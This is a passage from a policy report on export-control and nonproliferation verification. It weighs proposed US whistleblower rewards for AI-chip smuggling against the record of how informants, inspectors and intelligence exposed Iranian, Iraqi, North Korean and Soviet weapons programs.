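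BIS has so few officers that it can check only a small fraction of shipments and must choose where to look. An insider's tip is valuable because it can identify a specific warehouse to visit, but each tip also adds to the officers' workload and is useful only if someone has time to investigate it.

### What existing reward programs pay

Most proposals are modeled on the program that rewarded the Merrill Lynch whistleblowers, which Congress created in 2010 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, runs. By June 2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion. Since awards are 10 to 30 percent of a penalty, Grunewald infers that the tips contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS puts the figure lower, at more than $6 billion over the past decade, so the true total is probably near the bottom of his range.

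Neither number measures how much misconduct the program prevented. There is little research on this, though studies have linked the program to less fraudulent financial reporting, less insider trading and stronger compliance departments. Grunewald works at IAPS, and both publications argue for extending the model to exports, so they are not independent endorsements.

Someone who reports an export violation today can sometimes seek a reward from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) instead. FinCEN rewards tips about money laundering, and Congress extended the program to sanctions violations in 2022. BIS has encouraged export whistleblowers to apply. The program would cover tips about sales like ZTE's to Iran, because those sales violated sanctions.

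Reporting an ordinary chip-smuggling case might not qualify someone for a FinCEN reward. IAPS notes that FinCEN can pay only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a civil penalty from BIS alone does not count. The scheme also leaves out export violations with no clear link to sanctions or money laundering. Shipping a server from Malaysia to an unsanctioned company in Shanghai could break the chip controls without entitling the person who reported it to a reward.

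### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a whistleblower reward program inside BIS. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously on May 20, 2026. Anyone, including a foreigner, could report a violation through a secure website or anonymously through a lawyer. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, would have to open a formal investigation. It could then pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of any fine it collected. Fines from these cases would fund the program, so Congress would not need to appropriate new money.

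To qualify for a reward, a person must provide original information, meaning it comes from their own knowledge or analysis and is new to the Commerce Department. They must swear to it under penalty of perjury and may have to reveal their identity to collect the money. Federal employees doing their jobs do not qualify, nor do people on the main US blacklists.

In June 2026 Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, proposed a somewhat stronger House text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026). The differences would matter to someone deciding whether to report an illegal export.

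| Provision | Senate text | Kean's text |
|---|---|---|
| Is an award guaranteed? | No, BIS "may" pay | Yes, if the fine exceeds $1 million |
| Penalties won by other agencies | Not covered | BIS may also pay awards for these |
| First update to the whistleblower | Within 90 days | Within 60 days |
| Later updates | At least every 90 days | At least every 180 days |
| Employers who obstruct contact with the Commerce Department | No specific ban | Banned |
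| Employees who have reported only inside the company | Protection uncertain | Protected |
| Money the fund keeps from year to year | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million, adjusted for inflation |

The most important weakness of the Senate text is the word "may", which makes payment discretionary. A shipping manager who risks their career to report an illegal export would have no right to payment, even if the report led to a record fine. The sponsors have also overstated how often the bill requires updates. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes updates every 30 days, but the text the Senate passed requires them every 90 days.

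The bill is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a legislative tracking page from wtfvote.us. Kean then tried to add his text to the annual defense authorization bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. That attempt seems to have failed. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of the amendments that reached the House floor, shows only one by Kean, on counter-drone research. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (Picon, 2026, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*).

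House and Senate negotiators can still add provisions to the final version, and they have been discussing chip controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the package. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting, names three: the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of leading chips to China for at least 18 months; the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips; and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. The whistleblower bill is not among them and seemed likely to be excluded, though the negotiators had not released their text by December 4. If neither route succeeds before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors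 will have to reintroduce the bill.

### What happens to the person who reports

Kumagai had left his company before he wrote to CoCom, and Karni's accuser stayed anonymous. Yablon had neither protection, and Frits Veerman, who warned about Khan, lost his job. Under the Senate bill, an employee whose employer retaliates could sue in federal court and win reinstatement, twice the lost pay, and legal costs. The employee would have to sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years.

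The Commerce Department would also have to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. But it could share the name with other agencies, including foreign police, if the Secretary of Commerce thought their assurances of secrecy were adequate. In a public proceeding, it might have to reveal the name to the defendant. Yablon's experience suggests that leaks are at least as dangerous as formal disclosure, because a reporter who obtains an affidavit has no duty to protect the witness in it.

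The bill would bar awards to people who learn of a violation through certain jobs, such as conducting a company's internal audits or running its procedures for legal violations, which could affect lawyers and compliance staff. They could still receive an award if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, or if they reported the violation internally at least 120 days earlier. A lawyer in Yablon's position could rely on the obstruction exception, since Yablon had heard colleagues discuss destroying records.

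He would still have had to show that his information was new, because Reuters had already revealed the sales to Iran. BIS's share of the 2017 settlement was $661 million, of which it suspended $300 million. If he had qualified, a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the remaining $361 million would have been between $36 million and $108 million.

### Objections to paying for reports

Large rewards might tempt people to invent or exaggerate violations. To deter this, the bill has the perjury rule and a power to ban people who repeatedly file reports that are not credible. The SEC program has similar safeguards. Someone might also stage a violation in order to report it. Grunewald observes that conspirators would lose money this way, since a $10 million fine would yield an award of at most $3 million. The exception is an employee who lures an employer into a breach and leaves it to pay the fine. Grunewald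 knows of no example under existing programs, but the Senate text leaves some room for this because it does not expressly exclude people who took part in the violation. Not excluding them also has an advantage, since the people who know most about a smuggling route are usually those who helped run it.

Businesses have worried more that employees who can earn millions by going to the government will not warn the company first. In the SEC's 2021 fiscal year, three-quarters of whistleblowers had tried internal channels first, according to IAPS. That is reassuring, but the SEC encourages internal reporting. It can reward people who first raise a concern at work, even if their company then reports itself. The Senate bill offers less encouragement. Under the bill, BIS would set the size of an award by the accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness of the information, with no mention of internal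 reporting. An employee who waits for the company to act could lose the reward to a faster colleague.

Another worry is that BIS would have a financial interest in imposing fines, because it could spend whatever was left in the fund on general enforcement once it had paid all outstanding awards. IAPS recommends limiting the fund to awards and the cost of running the program.

The hardest problem is that many violations take place abroad. Foreign employees do come forward. The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, and Singapore's 2025 arrests over $390 million of AI servers followed an anonymous tip. But a reward under this bill is a share of the fine BIS collects, and a small reseller in Malaysia may have no assets in the United States or may be unable to pay a fine in proportion to what it shipped. BIS would also need the Malaysian government's help to pursue the reseller,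 and an American court would have little power to make it rehire a dismissed employee.

A program that pays informants a share of fines would have offered them little or nothing in two past cases. Karni's punishment was prison, which left no money to share. A 30 percent share of the fine on Toshiba Machine would have been worth less than $5,000, even if a fine from a Japanese court had counted toward an award. The program would work best against large companies with American business, such as server makers, distributors and manufacturers like TSMC, because BIS can fine them up to twice the value of an illegal transaction.

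The total available for awards may be modest. IAPS puts median annual export penalties since 2011 at $29 million, though one year exceeded $1 billion. If insiders had prompted every penalty in a median year, they would have shared at most about $9 million. The SEC has paid whistleblowers an average of roughly $150 million a year. A successful program could pay more than this comparison suggests, because better tips should lead to more penalties, but at first potential whistleblowers would see few examples of large awards.

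Whistleblowers might also wait years for the money. In the Merrill Lynch case, the bank settled in 2016 and the whistleblowers received their award in 2018, several years after the misconduct. Four years after Congress created the Treasury program, the department had still not issued final rules for awards. The Senate bill sets a deadline for the first review of a tip, but it requires only that the investigation end "within a reasonable amount of time" and sets no deadline for payment. Yablon went to the FBI in May 2012, and an employee in the same position would have waited until at least March 2017 for a fine from which BIS could pay an award.

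## Iran's procurement and hidden sites: how outside leads were checked

Offering informants a share of a company's fine would have done little in Iran, where the nuclear and missile buyers worked for the government and anyone who informed on them to foreigners risked execution. Outsiders therefore learned about the program mostly through suppliers, customs officers, satellites and foreign intelligence services. Iran got its first centrifuges from Khan, then spent decades buying materials and parts on the world market and built several sites in secret. Foreigners found many of these purchases and sites, but they could seldom prove much until someone had tested the goods or entered the building.

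### Hiding the buyer

An Iranian buyer under sanctions rarely orders in its own name. It uses a front company, set up to buy on its behalf, in a country that suppliers trust. The supplier ships the goods there, and a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, sends them on to Iran with new papers. Customs officials call this transshipment. *U.N. Panel Reports "Drastic" Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement*, from the Wisconsin Project, a US research group, adds that Iranian networks removed Iranian ports from shipping statements and lied about what the goods were for.

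*Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2015), the last from the group that monitored UN sanctions on Iran, describes a German case from 2012 and 2013 that shows the whole procurement chain. A German citizen, whom the panel calls Dr. B, bought vacuum pumps, valves and flame detectors through his own company. He exported them to a second company he owned in the United Arab Emirates, which sent them to a front company in Tehran. The front company occasionally changed its name, but its only customer was the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, which makes Iran's solid-fuel missiles and had been under UN sanctions since 2006. None of the goods was on a control list, so a customs officer who opened the crates would have seen ordinary industrial parts.

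Iran's buyers often chose goods just below the threshold for export controls. In November 2012, for example, a government stopped several hundred inverters bound for Iran. Inverters control the speed of a motor by changing the frequency of its electric current. Iran's centrifuges need about 1,000 hertz, but these inverters reached only 400, too low to be on any control list. Several experts told the panel that some of the inverters could be upgraded without difficulty, but the manufacturer said this was impossible.

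### From suspicion to conviction

Some purchases failed because the paperwork looked wrong. In 2011 a Finnish manufacturer agreed to sell a frequency converter, a device of the same kind, to an engineering company in Pakistan. The Pakistani freight forwarder then asked a Finnish forwarder to change the recipient to a company in Tehran. The Finnish forwarder did so and hid the change from the manufacturer, but the airline refused the cargo because its customs code matched the UN list of prohibited items. The forwarders next sent it to a trading company in Dubai, where customs officers impounded it over inconsistent documents. Finally, the Pakistani company asked for a new invoice naming the Dubai firm as the buyer, and the manufacturer refused. No informant appears to have helped the airline, the customs officers or the manufacturer. No court convicted anyone.

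Payments also leave records. In 2009 Manhattan's district attorney charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese metals trader who supplied Iran's missile program, with using false company names to move money through New York banks. Li stayed in China and never stood trial.

Undercover purchases are better at bringing a suspect to court, because investigators can choose the meeting place. American agents set up a fake export company that dealt with Amir Ardebili, an Iranian who bought military electronics for his government. In October 2007 they met him in Tbilisi, Georgia, where police arrested him. He pleaded guilty in the United States in 2008 and received a five-year sentence. His laptop also held the names of other American suppliers he had approached.

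One of the best-documented prosecutions began with roadside bombs in Iraq, from which American forces recovered at least 14 radio modules of the same make between 2008 and 2010. The modules were part of the remote detonators. Investigators used serial numbers to match them to the sales records of the manufacturer, in Minnesota. Those records led them to traders in Singapore, who had bought 6,000 of the modules in five shipments between August 2007 and February 2008 and had told the company that Singapore was the final destination. A freight forwarder had held the modules, combined them with other electronics and sent them to Iran.

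In October 2011, US prosecutors announced charges against four Singaporeans and their Iranian customer, Hossein Larijani, alleging that the traders had known about the American ban on exports to Iran. A Singapore court refused to extradite one of the four, Lim Yong Nam, but Indonesian police arrested him in 2014 and Indonesia sent him to the United States in 2016. He pleaded guilty that December, and in April 2017 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Larijani remained in Iran. Lim's sentencing came nine years after the first module was recovered, even though the physical evidence was about as strong as such evidence can be.

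Hamid Reza Hashemi, an American who ran a company in Tehran, was also arrested while traveling. According to the UN Panel of Experts, he shipped high-grade carbon fiber from the United States in 2008, falsely claiming it was for natural-gas tanks. British authorities intercepted a second load of about three tons in 2009. American agents arrested him when he flew to the United States in December 2012, and a court convicted him in November 2013. What first drew attention to him is not public.

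### The UN panel

The Security Council created the UN Panel of Experts in June 2010 and ended its work in 2015. The panel had at most eight experts and no agents or satellites of its own. Its first report, *Final Report* (2011), drew on consultations with governments, visits to examine seized goods, and governments' accounts of how they were applying the sanctions.

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014) covers 30 shipments or attempted purchases. Governments had acted on intelligence that the goods were for Iran's banned programs, and all but one of the interceptions took place in third countries. Only three of the items were on a control list. In eight cases the panel received no shipping papers, and in most of the others the papers named a trading company, a freight forwarder or a private individual as the recipient. Checking control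 lists and paperwork alone would have missed most of these goods.

The panel was more useful for confirmation. In December 2012 a government seized 7,200 kilograms of carbon fiber from the *Shahraz*, a ship bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The panel's experts examined the cargo and took a sample. The Japanese manufacturer, Toray, tested the material and confirmed it was strong enough to fall under UN controls. The shipper's address also matched that of a shipping line already under sanctions. Anyone could check those facts without trusting the government that made the seizure. In most other cases, though, the panel could not connect the goods to a banned program or organization.

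The panel seldom learned whether "intelligence" meant an agent, an intercepted phone call or a bank's report. The 30 cases therefore show that governments relied on secret information, but not how much of it came from people.

The panel also depended on governments to report violations, and during the nuclear negotiations they stopped doing so. It received no new procurement cases in its final year, and could not tell whether Iran was buying less or governments were keeping quiet to protect the talks. Britain told the panel about an active Iranian nuclear procurement network on April 20, 2015, four days before the report went to the Security Council's sanctions committee and too late for the panel to investigate. Another government described an attempt in January 2015 to buy compressors with false papers, but the supplier's parent company said it found no record of such a request. The number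 of cases in the panel's reports is therefore a poor guide to how much Iran was buying.

### The nuclear deal's purchasing channel

In July 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on limits to its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal, which set up a United Nations procurement channel. From January 2016, any government whose companies wanted to sell listed nuclear-related goods to Iran had to send the Council a proposal stating who would use the goods and for what purpose. A working group of the countries in the deal reviewed each proposal.

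The channel made breaches easier to detect. If inspectors found a listed item in Iran that the Council had not approved, the sale was a violation whatever Iran planned to do with it. Investigators no longer had to prove a link to a banned program, which the panel had failed to do in most of its cases.

The channel handled only a few dozen proposals, most of which the Council approved. The United Nations recorded early on that no government had reported a nuclear-related sale outside it. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because the UN depended on governments to report, as the panel had, and because goods below the control thresholds did not need approval. Many companies also avoided Iran after the United States left the deal in May 2018. The channel ended when UN sanctions returned in the fall of 2025.

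### Natanz and Kalaye Electric

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant near Natanz. The group is the political wing of an armed opposition movement, the Mujahedin-e Khalq. The council had the location right but wrongly described the plant as a factory for reactor fuel. That December, Albright and Hinderstein published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as an enrichment plant.

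The group credited its own contacts inside Iran. Journalists and former officials have suggested that Israel or another government gave it the information, and American agencies were already watching the site. The source has not been established. If it was a government, the exiles made state intelligence public, and Natanz should not count as proof of what exiles can find out themselves.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited Natanz in February 2003. His team saw more than a hundred centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls that Iran meant to fill with more than 50,000. Building the plant in secret did not in itself break Iran's obligations, because the rule then in force normally required a country to give the IAEA the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

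The clearer violation was at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that outwardly made watches. Iran said it had made centrifuge parts there but had never tested them with uranium. It did not let inspectors take samples until August 2003, after workers had renovated parts of the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had run centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002.

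Renovation failed to hide the work because environmental sampling needs so little material. In natural uranium, about 0.7 percent of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. A laboratory can measure that share in a single particle of dust, and a higher share means someone has enriched the uranium. The measurement does not show where the enrichment took place. Inspectors also found highly enriched uranium on equipment at Natanz, and Iran said the equipment had arrived contaminated from abroad. In 2005 Pakistan let the IAEA test Pakistani centrifuge parts, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. A room that has held AI chips keeps no such residue, so inspectors who arrive after the chips are gone cannot use this method.

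### Fordow

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and that their intelligence services had been watching it for several years. American officials believed that Iran had written only because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. They did not say which agents, intercepts or images had revealed it.

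Inspectors visited in late October and found halls for about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges. Sampling was of little use because no uranium work was under way, so they compared the building with Iran's drawings, and Iran's account of the site's history with satellite images. Iran said that it had chosen the site in 2007, but commercial images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The images could not establish what the earlier tunnels were for. The strongest evidence of the plant's purpose was its size. It was far too small to fuel a power station but large enough to enrich uranium for roughly one bomb a year.

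### The weapons-study documents and the stolen archive

In 2004 the United States obtained a large set of documents about suspected Iranian weapons research, reportedly on a laptop that a human source had smuggled out of the country. It showed them to the IAEA in 2005. They described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a new payload for the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile. Iran called them forgeries. The governments that had supplied the documents often did not allow the agency to give Iran copies, so Iran could complain that it had to answer evidence it could not keep.

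With nothing to swab, the IAEA looked for agreement between independent sources. By 2011 it had information from more than ten governments and had interviewed a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran. It compared names, dates and technical details across this material and judged it credible overall. In 2014 the UN Panel of Experts noted that the IAEA had since received more information supporting its analysis. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort related to nuclear weapons until the end of 2003, and that there were no credible signs of such work after 2009.

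More evidence came from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, whose agents broke into a Tehran warehouse on January 31, 2018, and took about half a ton of papers and disks from the old program. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of them that April. In September he said another warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran, stored nuclear equipment and material.

The IAEA did not visit Turquzabad until early 2019, after Iran had cleared containers from the site, but its samples still contained particles of processed uranium. The IAEA (2025) reports that in 2020 it sampled two more undeclared sites, Varamin and one it calls "Marivan", and found such particles at both. Iran had refused access to both for months. The agency did not sample a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had already cleared thoroughly. The IAEA does not name its sources, but the archive is widely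 thought to have pointed it to Varamin and Marivan.

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had not credibly explained the undeclared material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It judged that all three places had belonged to an organized secret program that ran until the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that this was the first time the agency had directly linked all four sites to the missing nuclear material. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

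Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the report relied on data Israel had fabricated, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2025). In its official reply, Iran said its security authorities had found clues that sabotage had contaminated the sites. Fabrication alone is hard to believe, because inspectors found uranium at every site they sampled. Sabotage could explain the particles, but only if someone had planted them at three separate places under Iranian control. Inspectors cannot tell from the particles who left them, so the case also rests on the documents, which came from an enemy of Iran.

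### How the IAEA uses intelligence from governments

The IAEA's statute says its members should share information that would help the agency, but lets each member decide what would help. In the early 1990s, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret program, the board confirmed that the agency could use such information and ask to visit undeclared places. In 1993 American officials showed the board secret satellite images of North Korea to support a request for a special inspection, which North Korea refused.

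Today, IAEA analysts normally begin by comparing a tip with the country's declarations, commercial images, trade data and earlier samples. If questions remain, the agency usually asks the country to explain. In countries that apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' rights, the agency can then ask to visit and take samples, even at undeclared places. The May 2025 assessment drew on all relevant information available to the agency, whatever its origin.

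Russia and several other countries have objected that using outside intelligence lets governments steer the IAEA with false information. The agency has sometimes caught false intelligence. In March 2003 it showed that letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries, after the United States and Britain had cited the supposed deal. In 2007 a senior diplomat at the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that almost all the intelligence it had received since 2002 had proved wrong. Later intelligence about Iran's Fordow site proved correct.

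*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that nuclear inspectors looking for secret sites depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, alongside their own limited information. The older IAEA system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker knows of no major failure in countries that apply the Additional Protocol. Iran applied it provisionally between 2003 and 2006 and again under the nuclear deal, but stopped in February 2021.

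Governments may withhold tips to protect their sources. If only a few people knew a fact, a question from inspectors about it can help the suspected country identify the source. Tips could leak from the IAEA, which employs people from many countries and whose confidential reports regularly reach the press. A government may also want to learn more first, as those watching Khan's network did, or to save the disclosure for a useful moment in negotiations. Western powers kept their knowledge of Fordow to themselves for years. After Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, the United States did not brief the agency until the following April, by which time Syria had cleared the ruins.

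### The exile group's later claims

After its success at Natanz, the National Council of Resistance got attention for every later announcement, but several of these did badly when checked. In September 2010 it said that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant in tunnels near Abyek, west of Tehran. American officials replied that they had known about the tunnels for years and had no reason to think they were nuclear.

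In February 2015, during the final months of the nuclear negotiations, the National Council of Resistance of Iran claimed that Iran had an underground enrichment site in Tehran called Lavizan-3. Its evidence included a photograph of a heavy shielded door. Jeffrey Lewis, the scholar who had collected the evidence on Tinner, and his colleagues found the same picture on the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. They identified the site as belonging to a firm that makes identity documents. No one has since produced evidence of enrichment there.

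The group has also had partial successes, and says that it pointed to tunnels near Qom in 2005, long before the Fordow announcement. But it wants to overthrow the Iranian government and benefits from alarming headlines. Its record and motives support treating its claims as leads and checking each one before acting. Such checks can take few resources. Lewis's team used public websites and satellite images, and no inspector had to enter the building.

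### What inspectors can still see

The IAEA gradually lost its ability to monitor Iran. The IAEA (2025) says that Iran removed the agency's surveillance and monitoring equipment in June 2022, and that the agency can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made. The agency stopped all verification in Iran when the bombing began on June 13, 2025, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. That September, an agreement in Cairo set out how inspections would resume, but Iran ended it on November 20, the day the IAEA's board demanded fuller reports.

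UN sanctions returned on September 28, 2025. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), issued in February, this restored the agency's duty to verify that Iran had suspended all enrichment. Iran calls the measure null and void. The agency therefore had more to check without gaining better access. Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites until the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026.

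The table shows what the agency could establish afterward. It draws mainly on the February report and the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Subject | Last direct check | Knowledge since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspections in 2026 | Inspectors still visit |
| Research reactors, laboratories and waste store that escaped damage in June 2025 | Between October 2025 and February 2026 | No access or reports after the February attacks |
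| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Before June 13, 2025 | Satellites show damage and activity, but not its purpose |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | None | Exact location unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 432.9 kg verified before June 13, 2025 | Estimate of 440.9 kg on that date; present size and location unknown |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | No access since February 2021 | Nothing |

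Little improved during the rest of the year. That September, Farrey (2026) told the board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, a joint statement on behalf of four Western governments, that inspectors had entered no declared site since June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the following quarter were at Bushehr.

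Uranium at 60 percent is close to weapons grade, and the IAEA aims to check such material every month. In PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, warns that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs. Since losing access, the agency has relied mostly on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. A truck might be there to remove containers or to repair a road, and the agency says it cannot confirm the purpose of activity at the bombed sites without going in.

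The new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows that inspectors can do little with a lead if they lack access. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe that the plant is in the tunnel network, but in November 2026 the agency still did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Foreign intelligence services may know more, but there is no public sign that they have given the agency information it can verify.

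The United States has meanwhile offered money and possible relocation to people who report on Iran's nuclear sites, equipment and staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran*. Iran now uses the offer as an argument against inspections. It told IAEA members in November 2026 that what inspectors learn could reach Washington and help plan further attacks, and that a $20 million reward made confidentiality harder to trust, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). This may be a pretext, since Iran was restricting inspections years before the bombing, but the concern is plausible because the United States sits on the IAEA's board and has bombed the sites that the inspectors want to enter.

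## How often insiders gave the first lead in weapons cases

Only a few governments know who first found Iran's Natanz and Fordow sites, so it is unclear how much those discoveries relied on informants and how much on instruments. In some other weapons cases that are better documented, instruments worked well for detecting large objects, activities that left a distinctive trace, and materials that inspectors could handle. They worked poorly when a state hid its work in ordinary-looking buildings that inspectors had no right to enter.

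### A radar and a plutonium sample

In July 1983 an American spy satellite photographed an unfinished radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help run a national missile defense. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, the ten-story structure had been under construction for several years, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery. *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, attributes the photographs to a routine sweep, which suggests that no informant had told the Americans where to look.

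The images showed where the radar stood and which way it faced, which was enough to establish a breach. Moscow insisted that the station was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar's orientation contradicted the treaty. In 1989, six years after the satellite found the radar, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the breach to the Soviet parliament, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

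In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, which included less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated all of the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and by July the results contradicted this account.

Part of the evidence came from americium-241, which forms as one isotope of plutonium decays. Chemically separating plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so its share shows how long ago the last separation took place. The samples contained differing amounts of americium. According to IPPNW (2023), a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, the IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) recounts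 that the plutonium also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same operation.

The samples could not show whether the hidden plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so inspectors needed to test the waste. American satellite images that the IAEA's board later saw showed two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had planted trees to disguise. North Korea refused an inspection, calling the sites military and complaining that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the agency's reply that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it had learned about the sites. Because the measurements came first, it was much harder to dismiss the request as a pretext supplied by Washington.

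North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's board found it in breach on April 1. Inspectors never settled how much plutonium it had produced. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) reported work at one of the two waste sites, which could make any future check harder.

### Iraq before 1991

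Iraq hid a far larger program for longer. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered it, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was the calutron, which uses a strong magnet to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter and heavier atoms separate. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and abandoned them as slow and wasteful, and foreign analysts assumed that Iraq would not use them. Iraq began work on them in 1982 at Tuwaitha, a research site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and the secret work went on in neighboring buildings.

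The purchases attracted little attention because laboratories everywhere buy the same vacuum parts and electronics. Iraq ordered the huge iron cores for its magnets from European foundries as rough castings and machined them at home. Its main production plant, at Tarmiya, had a 175-megawatt substation, enough to run a large AI data center, but an underground cable carried the power to the site. The plant also lacked the air defenses and rows of fences that analysts look for around a secret site.

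In the Gulf War, American planners listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. A plane diverted from another mission hit it with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Bombers then destroyed the site, although nobody had worked out what it was for.

In May 1991, during the first UN inspection after the war, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a vast electromagnetic enrichment project. According to The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), at least three Iraqi officials with detailed knowledge had defected by September, and a tip from one led inspectors to the room in Baghdad that held the program's documents.

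Inspectors got physical confirmation on June 28, 1991, when they arrived without notice at a military compound near Fallujah. The guards refused to let them search it but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Team members chased and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq then declared its enrichment programs.

No public record shows that any of Iraq's roughly 27,000 nuclear staff told a foreign government about the calutrons before the war. The defectors spoke after Iraq had lost, when a foreign government was eager to hear them and inspectors were available to check what they said.

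### Soviet biological weapons and the Syrian reactor

The treaty that banned biological weapons took effect in 1975 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. Fermenters for vaccines look much like fermenters for weapons, and neither gives off much that a satellite can detect.

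American analysts suspected several Soviet sites, partly from satellite images. Then in April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Reports reached the West through Russian émigrés within months. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible, and outsiders could not go and check.

The scale of the program became clear only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied any weapons work. In 1992 Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and gave an account similar to Pasechnik's. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the same year that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A team led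 by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, which gained access 13 years after the outbreak, confirmed the leak in 1994 by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

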